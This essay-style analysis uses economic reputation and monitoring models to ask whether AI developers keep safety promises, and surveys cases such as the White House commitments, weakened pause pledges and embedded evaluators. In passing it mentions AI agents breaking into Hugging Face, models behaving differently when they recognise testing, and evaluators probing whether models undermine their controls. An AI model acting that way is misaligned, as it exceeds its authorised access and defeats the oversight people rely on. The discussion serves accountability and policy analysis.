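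In this example p is fixed, but an opportunist chooses when to keep its word, knowing that people are drawing conclusions from its behavior. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) applied Kreps and Wilson's approach to governments and inflation. *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) did the same, using the costs from Barro's earlier model with Gordon. In Barro's 1986 model, a committed policymaker always delivers zero inflation. An opportunist may do the same or choose the discretionary rate, b/a, which permanently reveals its type.

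The policymaker serves a term of known length. In the last period, the opportunist breaks its promise because it has no further use for trust. In earlier periods, it compares the gain from surprise inflation now with the benefit of people's trust in the next period. The table applies Barro's equations to a term of twenty periods, with a discount factor of 0.9, an initial belief of 30%, and a policymaker that has kept its promise in every period so far.

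| Period | Belief that the policymaker is committed | Chance that an opportunist keeps the promise | Inflation people expect, as a share of b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| 18 | 30% | 96% | 0.03 |
| 19 | 31% | 36% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 56% | 0% | 0.44 |

For seventeen periods both types keep inflation at zero. People rightly expect this, but they learn nothing about which type they have, because an opportunist would have produced the same record. Their confidence that they don't have an opportunist starts to rise only when an opportunist might have broken the promise.

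In periods 18 and 19 the opportunist chooses at random whether to keep its promise or inflate. If people were sure that an opportunist would inflate, they would take anyone who kept the promise to be committed, and the opportunist would keep it to gain that trust. If they were sure that an opportunist would keep the promise, keeping it would earn no extra trust, and the opportunist would prefer to inflate. With the probabilities in the table, it does equally well either way.

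Between periods 19 and 20 of Barro's model, people become much more confident that the policymaker is committed to low inflation, but they expect just as much inflation as before. An opportunist is now less likely but certain to inflate, and the two changes cancel out. Barro called this "a puzzling finding" and tried a different cost function, which gave nearly the same result. If the same held for an AI developer, outsiders could reasonably think better of the company after each promise it kept and still be no more confident about its next decision.

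This suspicion hurts the committed policymaker, who delivers zero inflation when people expect 0.44 b/a, because inflation below expectations causes a recession. Backus and Driffill used the same mechanism in a 1984 version of their paper to explain why an attempt to bring inflation down may cause a recession even when prices adjust freely. An honest AI developer could similarly pay for full safeguards while customers insist on expensive checks, because a less honest company might be behaving the same way for now.

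Barro's version avoids two weaknesses of his earlier model with Gordon. It works even when everyone knows when the relationship will end, and it has only one equilibrium. But an impatient opportunist, with a discount factor of one half or less, still breaks its promise in the first period.

Driffill's *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* allowed for a wider range of possible government aims and still found that people's uncertainty kept inflation low. Rogoff was more sceptical, objecting that small changes in what people are assumed to know can greatly change the results of such models. Barro would have preferred a theory that relied less on the traits of individuals and more on institutions.

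### What patience can secure

Barro's results depend on the particular types he chose. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a much more general result. If people give some probability, however small, to an actor being a type that always behaves in the way the actor would most like to commit to, then a sufficiently patient actor does nearly as well, in any equilibrium, as if everyone knew it was committed.

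The proof works by counting the occasions on which people can fail to trust someone who always keeps promises. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, sets it out in a few lines. Suppose a developer keeps every promise, whatever its real type. Let μ be people's initial belief that it is committed, and suppose they rely on a promise only if they think the chance that the developer will keep it is at least h. Whenever the developer keeps a promise that people thought less likely than that, Bayes' rule multiplies their belief that it is committed by more than 1/h. The belief never falls while the developer keeps its word, and it cannot exceed 1. The number of periods in which people do not rely on the developer is therefore at most

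K = log μ / log h.

With an initial belief of 30% and a threshold of 90%, K is 11.4, so outsiders distrust the developer in at most eleven periods, however long it stays in business. If the initial belief is 1%, the limit is 43 periods.

Suppose a period of trust is worth 1 to the developer and a period of distrust 0. In the worst case, the eleven periods of distrust all come first, and the discounted average is q¹¹, where q is the discount factor. This is about 0.90 if q is 0.99, but only 0.31 if q is 0.9. An opportunist could keep every promise, so its discounted average in equilibrium must be at least this high. The guarantee is strong for a very patient developer but weak for one that expects its market to change completely in a few years.

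The theorem concerns what the developer earns, and as Wolitzky points out, it does not imply that the developer always keeps its word. People only have to expect the developer to act like the committed type in the next period, not conclude that it is that type.

Levine and Fudenberg's result also applies to audiences who each deal with the actor once. Wolitzky explains how it can fail when the audience is patient too. For example, a government may suspect that a developer will behave well only until the government drops its plans to legislate. More good conduct cannot remove this suspicion, because all of it happens while legislation is still possible.

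Outsiders also need to distinguish a developer's commitment to safety from its commitment to keeping promises. A company whose leaders care deeply about safety may still break its promises. The planner in Kydland and Prescott's model abandons its plans because it wants the best outcome for everyone. Heavy spending on safety research may show that a developer cares about outcomes, but outsiders who want to know whether it will honour a particular threshold need to see what it does when it believes the threshold is a mistake.

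### When the wish to look good does harm

In the cases discussed so far, wanting a good reputation makes an opportunist behave better. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which it makes an honest expert behave so much worse that nobody benefits from the expert.

The expert is a car mechanic. Half of the cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. A motorist gains u from the right repair, loses a larger amount, w, from the wrong one, and gets nothing by staying away. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done but not what the cars needed.

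Suppose u is 1, w is 2 and motorists start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is dishonest, because an honest mechanic would replace an engine only half the time. After eight replacements in a row, motorists think he is more than 70% likely to be dishonest and stay away for good.

Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row, and an eighth car needs a new engine. Replacing that engine too would end the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove the mechanic honest, since the dishonest type never does one. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, a mechanic who is patient enough does the tune-up. With these numbers, a discount factor of 0.75 is enough.

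Motorists can work this out, so nobody hires a mechanic who has just replaced seven engines in a row. A seventh replacement would therefore cost the mechanic all future customers, so after six the mechanic does a tune-up instead, and motorists stay away at that point too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first customer. Wolitzky (2024) goes through the proof in *Reputation in Markets*, including the case where motorists sometimes refuse a mechanic they know to be honest. The honest mechanic's payoff then falls towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1. Patience causes the damage here, whereas it helps the actor in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem.

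*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) examines which conditions produce this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and any action that attracts them must carry some risk of making the expert look dishonest. Letting motorists see how repairs turned out does not help unless that information is perfectly accurate. The possibility that a mechanic always does the right repair helps only if motorists consider it likely enough.

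An AI developer deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold is in a position like the mechanic's, because outsiders see the decision but not most of the evidence. Suppose outsiders take each release without extra safeguards as a sign of carelessness. After several such releases, an honest developer whose next model is also harmless might hold the model back to avoid looking careless, or add conspicuous safeguards the model doesn't need instead of doing more useful safety work. The same fear could discourage a developer from reporting accidents, since a company that searches hard for problems will find more of them and could look careless for reporting them.

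The damage is unlikely to be as complete as the mechanic's. An unnecessary safeguard usually does much less harm than a missing one. Ely and Välimäki also showed that the parties can avoid the loss when all of them have long-run objectives, as governments and large business customters often do. An audience with such objectives can tolerate several decisions that look bad while it learns whether they were right.

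### Whether a company has a type

These models mostly assume that an actor's type never changes, but a company's type can change if it gets new leaders or owners, or runs short of money. Barro allowed for this by suggesting that the term length in his model could represent how long a policymaker's type lasts, rather than how long the policymaker holds office.

Evidence about a developer's type becomes less useful over time because the type can change. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that new leaders or owners give the developer a new type, and that any new type has a 30% chance of being committed. If outsiders were 68% confident that the developer was committed after it kept one costly promise, and they see no further evidence, they should be about 53% confident five years later. Distrust also fades. If the developer had instead broken the promise and shown itself to be an opportunist,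 their confidence that it was committed would rise from zero to about 12% over the same five years.

A small chance that a company's competence will change can also give it more reason to protect its reputation. Wolitzky describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which firms are either competent or inept, and only competent ones can make an effort. Customers see the quality of the product but not the effort. If a firm's type never changes, a long run of good results makes customers almost certain that it is competent. One bad result would then do little harm, so the firm has less reason to make an effort. Customers foresee this, and the incentive disappears from the start. If the firm might have become inept since last year, customers keep watching for signs of it, and a competent firm has to keep proving itself. But if a firm's type is redrawn at random every period, customers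 can't use its record to predict its future quality, and the firm again has no reason to make an effort.

Wolitzky also reports a result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson that extends Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee to actors whose type may change. When the type is fixed, the guarantee covers what the actor can expect at the start of the relationship. If the type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn, a similar guarantee also applies at every later stage, even after a bad record. That chance must be large enough for people to take seriously, but the guarantee weakens only slowly as it shrinks.

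A business's name can provide continuity between owners. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* summarise a model from David Kreps's essay *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, in which each owner runs a business for one period and then sells its name. An owner earns 1 by treating customers honestly and 2 by cheating them. Buyers will pay a price P for a name with a clean record and nothing for one with a record of cheating. An honest owner therefore earns 1 + P in total and a cheat earns 2, so honesty is more profitable if P is greater than 1. In that case, even an owner who is about to leave has a reason to behave well, which partly answers Taylor's worry about committees whose members keep changing.

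This suggests that shareholders who plan to sell their stake in an AI company can still want it to keep its promises, but only if the share price reflects its reputation for doing so. If buyers mainly pay for expected sales of the next model, the price may rise when the company breaks a promise that was delaying the release. In the Mailath and Samuelson model, competent newcomers tend to buy middling reputations and improve them, while some inept ones buy excellent reputations and run them down. A change of control at a trusted developer could therefore be a reason to scrutinize it more closely.

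A company's type may also be something it builds. In another model that Wolitzky presents, by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn about quality mainly from failures, a firm with a good reputation keeps investing because a failure would badly damage that reputation, while a firm with a poor one may stop because it has little reputation left to lose. If customers learn mainly from outstanding successes, a firm invests until it has a good reputation and then relaxes for a while. News about AI safety seems closer to the first case, since an accident attracts attention and its absence usually doesn't. If so, dismissing a developer completely after one failure could remove much of its remaining incentive to improve.

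### Tests an opportunist would have failed

In Barro and Gordon's reputational equilibrium, even an opportunist keeps every promise, as it does in the first seventeen periods of Barro's later model. Concern for reputation leads it to keep them, so the record doesn't distinguish it from a committed actor. A kept promise is evidence of a developer's commitment only if an opportunist might have broken it because preserving trust did not seem worthwhile.

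In what economists call a separating equilibrium, a committed actor does something an opportunist will not copy. Driffill contrasts Barro's results with a model by the economist John Vickers, in which the types separate this way instead of behaving alike. A developer would do the equivalent by accepting a loss that an opportunist in its position would have refused.

Outsiders can judge much better whether a developer has kept a commitment if the developer said beforehand what keeping it would involve. A company that delays a model might be honouring a commitment, or the model might not have been ready. If the company decides only afterwards which delays count as kept commitments, it can choose the flattering ones and leave out the times it released a model anyway. Outsiders can recognise both success and failure more easily if the company has already stated what would trigger a delay, how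 long it would last and what evidence would end it. They also need some idea of what the company gave up by delaying, such as customers who went to a rival that released its own model in the meantime.

A drawback of announcing a test is that it tells an opportunist what to pass. If every customer and regulator judges a company by whether it keeps one well-known promise, an opportunist has more to gain from keeping it. That could easily raise p, the chance that an opportunist keeps the promise, from 20% to 60%. Passing the test would then raise a 30% belief that the company is not an opportunist only to 42%. The most informative tests are therefore those in which the company would clearly gain more from breaking the promise than it could expect to earn from being trusted.

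Most companies probably fall somewhere between purely committed and purely opportunistic, and will keep a promise unless it costs them too much. If a developer gives up $100 million to keep its word, outsiders learn that its limit is at least that high, but they learn much less about whether it would give up $10 billion.

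## Can outsiders see whether a safety promise was kept?

A developer loses trust for breaking a promise only if somebody notices. Outsiders usually see only indirect evidence about an AI developer, such as a risk report, an accident or a complaint from a former employee. None of these is as clear as a published inflation rate. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that outsiders see only a noisy signal of whether a promise was kept.

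### Why honest actors sometimes lose trust

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the problem in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether demand has weakened or a member has secretly sold more than its share. The firms can deter cheating by abandoning the agreement for several periods whenever the price drops below a certain level, because each firm knows that its own cheating could set off this price war.

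Nobody cheats in the model, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work out that no member is to blame, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't respond to a low price, cheating would go unpunished and they would all start to cheat.

The same logic applies to a developer's promise. Suppose a period of trust is worth 1 to the developer and a period of distrust 0, and that breaking the promise gains it an extra g. Outsiders see a bad sign with probability d if the developer breaks the promise and with a lower probability, f, if it keeps it. After a bad sign they distrust the developer for T periods. If q is the discount factor, the value of being trusted, V, for a developer that always keeps its promises satisfies

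V = 1 + q[(1 − f)V + f · qᵀV].

The promise is credible if

g ≤ q(d − f)(1 − qᵀ)V.

The right-hand side represents the deterrent to a breach. A breach raises the chance of a bad sign by d − f, and after a bad sign the developer loses T periods of trust. The table sets q to 0.9 and g to 1, so the developer gains as much from a breach as one period of trust is worth.

| Chance of a bad sign after a breach | Chance of a bad sign after a kept promise | Shortest period of distrust that prevents a breach | Share of time an honest developer spends distrusted |
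|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 periods | 0% |
| 90% | 2% | 2 periods | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 periods | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | None is long enough | – |

In the third row, a developer that never breaks a promise still spends a third of its time distrusted. It would gain by breaking its promise if outsiders forgave it after four periods, even though they might think that fairer. In the last row, even permanent distrust does not deter a breach, because a breach hardly changes the chance of a bad sign and the developer expects to lose its reputation before long whatever it does.

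Accidents alone are a poor sign of whether a developer kept a safety promise, because most breaches cause none. If a breach raised the chance of a visible accident from 0.1% to 2% per period, the threat of permanent distrust after an accident would deter the developer only from breaches that gained it less than about a sixth of what being trusted is worth to it per period. Outsiders therefore need to see something of the safeguards themselves.

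### Private forecasts

A central bank often acts on information that the public does not have. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, considered a bank that privately forecasts how much money people will want to hold. If the bank expects them to want more, it should supply more to keep prices stable. If inflation follows, the forecast may have been an honest mistake or a pretext for surprise inflation. Publishing the forecast would not settle which it was, because a bank that wanted inflation could publish a forecast that justified it. As in the cartel, people can restrain the bank by withdrawing trust whenever inflation passes some limit, but they will sometimes punish an honest mistake.

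An AI developer's capability tests resemble the bank's forecast. A developer may judge that a model is below a dangerous threshold and release it without the stronger safeguards. If someone later uses the model to do serious harm, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer misjudged the model or wanted to release it anyway.

### How noise wears a reputation out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under fairly general conditions an opportunist cannot pass for a committed type forever if outsiders see only noisy signs of what it does. It would have to behave almost exactly like the committed type, or outsiders would eventually tell the two apart. But if outsiders expected both types to behave alike, they would put any bad sign down to chance. The opportunist would then lose nothing by breaking its promises, so it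 would break them and outsiders would find out.

Outsiders can take a long time to learn whether a developer keeps its safety promises. Suppose they are 95% confident that a developer is committed, meaning it keeps every promise, and that bad signs follow 10% of kept promises and half of broken ones. An opportunist that breaks one promise in ten would then produce bad signs 14% of the time. If outsiders know these rates, a single bad sign lowers their confidence only from 95% to 93%. It would take an average of about 370 promises for an opportunist to bring their confidence down to 50%. Since a developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, an opportunist could keep a good reputation for decades.

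These calculations also assume that outsiders know how reliable the signs are. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation Building under Uncertain Monitoring*, studied a case where the actor knows this but its audience does not. The actor may then fail to earn a good reputation even if it always behaves well, because the audience cannot interpret what it sees. It may also have to take some actions mainly to teach the audience how to read the signs. An AI developer could do something similar by letting outsiders plant a known fault and see whether the developer's checks find it. If the checks find it, a clean report from them becomes more informative.

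### Targets that are easy to watch

A promiser can also choose a target that outsiders can check. Stokey examines this choice using a model by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, in which a central bank controls inflation either by fixing the exchange rate or by setting how fast the money supply grows. Neither method controls inflation exactly, because a fixed exchange rate lets in changes in foreign inflation and a money-growth target leaves inflation exposed to changes in how quickly people spend. The public can see the exchange rate directly, but it can judge money growth only from the inflation that follows.

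If the bank could bind itself, it would target either the exchange rate or money growth, whichever controlled inflation more closely. If it has to rely on reputation, it prefers the exchange rate even when that controls inflation somewhat less well. People can see at once whether the bank has kept an exchange-rate promise, so the threat of losing their trust is enough to make the bank keep it, and they never have to withdraw that trust. Under a money-growth target, they sometimes withdraw trust from a bank that did nothing wrong.

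The size of this advantage depends on how much harm distrust does. In Stokey's version, each unit of extra variance in inflation adds one unit of loss. Ignoring discounting, the exchange rate is therefore better if its extra variance is less than the added loss per period of distrust multiplied by the share of time the bank would be distrusted under the other method. If that added loss is 3 and the bank would be distrusted a third of the time, it should accept up to 1 unit of extra variance in return for a promise people can check.

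Stokey also distinguishes observability, which is how clearly people can see what the bank does, from transparency, which usually means how clearly they can see its aims. A developer can explain its reasoning at length without making its conduct easier to check.

A promise to keep catastrophic risk low is close to what people care about but very hard to check. Under the policy Anthropic issued in February 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anyone can see whether a report appeared on time, but the model it describes may still be dangerous. A promise to apply particular safeguards to every model above a fixed amount of training computation would fall between these two. It would require safeguards on some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but an auditor could check it without deciding how dangerous each model was.

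Promises that are easy to watch can also draw attention away from serious risks. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. A developer could keep every promise about public releases and still run those risks.

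### Thresholds that tests cannot settle

Biology is the clearest example of Anthropic's difficulty in telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 the company described a "zone of ambiguity" there. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

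If the developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders cannot accuse it of ignoring the threshold. Anthropic's practice of applying the stronger safeguards whenever it is unsure makes the promise easier to monitor, because outsiders only have to check whether the safeguards are on. But some models then carry safeguards they do not need, which could become expensive under a standard more demanding than ASL-3.

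A dispute over a different threshold shows how much wording can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup had passed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and used one of its leading indicators to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

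METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible, but it left readers more confident than the company was, and they learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

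### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that pre-release tests could not have caught problems like the one behind the break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also learn little about a company's procedures from testing a finished model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

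Developers had already given outsiders some deeper access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and invited evaluators to work inside the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine the unpublished material and publish a conclusion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines these announcements with the terms reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal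 AI Tools* (2026) and quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with company equipment and workspace | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each project needs, which may include source code, training data and unreleased models |
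| Who may publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors |
| What the company can remove or delay | Information in sensitive categories set in advance, with Anthropic deciding what falls within them | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on it | In Apollo's case, how removals affected its conclusions |

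Each of OpenAI's assessors has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

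Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This kind of access can improve both columns of probabilities in the earlier table. Evaluators are more likely to notice a broken promise, and they can also clear a developer that outsiders wrongly suspect. Moving from the third row to the second would cut the share of time an honest developer is distrusted from 33% to 4%, so a developer with good practices has a selfish reason to let evaluators in.

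METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report from inside Anthropic, shows that readers may still have to take a lot on trust. METR, a nonprofit, could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. Even the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

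### Who evaluates the evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that sceptics in the industry point to financial as well as personal ties, and that these would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

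Money is a problem for other evaluators too. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company plans to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support these evaluators' funding, access and independence.

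METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR wrote that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, and that the company could have described the speed of its research more informatively. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either criticism. But both were about the company's reasoning and wording, so they are weaker evidence of what METR would do if its verdict could stop a major release.

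Occasional criticism would not be enough to deter breaches. Suppose an evaluator criticises a developer after one in ten broken promises and one in a hundred kept ones. Its criticism is then good evidence of a breach, because it is ten times as likely after a broken promise as after a kept one. But with the discount factor and gain from the earlier table, the promise would not be credible even if any criticism led to permanent distrust, because nine in ten breaches would go uncriticised.

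Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could judge for themselves whether the conclusions followed, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. When evaluators can follow this advice, it is a good answer to the worry about social ties. The evaluators who assessed Anthropic in October largely could not, because the company had removed most of the best evidence.

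Cotra also thinks that much of the talk about verification is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent. More evaluators would reduce the dependence on METR's social circle, but they would not by themselves show clearly whether a company had kept a vague promise.

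Gyges is right that Anthropic can end METR's access, but outsiders would easily notice, just as they notice when a central bank abandons a fixed exchange rate. A developer that wanted less scrutiny would do better to keep its evaluators and limit what they can see. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements already fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. On 4 December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its project, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model acting against its users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

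## What have AI developers done when a promise became costly?

AI developers have kept many promises, but most were easy to keep. An opportunist, meaning a developer that keeps its word only when doing so benefits it, would have kept them too. Keeping a promise has meant losing money, time or an important customer in only a few cases.

### The White House promises of 2023

The broadest evidence concerns the promises companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as reporting a model's limitations or restricting access to its weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.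 Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The average score was 53.3%. Scores varied much more between promises than between the leading companies.

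| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test models for all the listed types of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
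| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which is also how companies advertise them. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. They scored next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

The burden of keeping a promise explains only part of the scores. Companies also have good reason to keep security details private, and some of the eleven mostly don't develop their own models. But secrecy can't explain the low scores for rewarding people who report flaws, because such a reward works only if people know about it. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no models that generate either and so had little or nothing to do.

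A zero does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that it had kept one. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers could not tell what the companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI's score of 83.3% therefore shows that it documented much of what it had promised, but gives little idea of how it would behave if keeping a promise went against its interests.

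### Pledges to pause

Keeping a promise to stop developing a model could be much more expensive. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported that even the leading developers were retreating from such promises. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

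Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards. Both points are good reasons not to read much into a C+ or an F, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which rests largely on a comparison of the companies' own past and current policies.

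The reviewers criticized companies for changing their pledges, not for reaching a threshold at which they had promised to pause and continuing anyway. Evidence of that kind of breach has to come from promises that were still in force when they became inconvenient.

### Computing power for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and invited researchers to join. Keeping the promise meant diverting scarce chips from training new models or serving ChatGPT customers.

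Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never given it anything near the promised 20%. Leike said that safety had come second to products, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026). OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to help meet its safety goals.

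Nobody outside OpenAI can show conclusively that it broke the promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company never explained how it would count the 20%. But the promise should have become easier to keep, since it covered only the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company was acquiring many more. Refusing the team's early requests is hard to reconcile with a serious plan to keep the promise.

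An opportunistic company would have acted in much the same way, since the announcement helped OpenAI recruit immediately and most of what it promised was due later. OpenAI may also have meant the promise in July 2023 and had different people in charge of keeping it by the following spring. That November, Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Either way, the result was the same for researchers who had joined because of the promise.

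### Google's late report

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It had promised the White House it would publish reports for all significant new public releases. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. A short report followed about three weeks later, and a much fuller one in June. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

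Writing up tests that Google had already run would have cost very little compared with training the model. If Google had expected to lose even a modest amount of business over a late report, it would have assigned a few people to finish it. The delay therefore suggests that Google expected only a small penalty.

Google may sincerely have thought that its promise did not yet apply. But the company decides which releases to call experimental, so it also decides when its promise applies. An opportunist could use the same label every time. On the other hand, a company that wanted to hide its test results would have had little reason to publish a fuller report later. Lateness is weak evidence of bad intentions, but it shows that a company in a hurry may be late in keeping even an easy promise. Google's score of 76.7% doesn't reflect the episode, because Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting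 evidence in December 2024.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards that it had promised for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The company said it had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous weapons information, and more than a hundred security measures to protect the model's weights.

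Anthropic reported that an early version of the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24% and led it to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. The extra computing was substantial for a company that was short of chips. But the safeguards blocked only a narrow range of topics that few customers needed, and the release was not obviously delayed.

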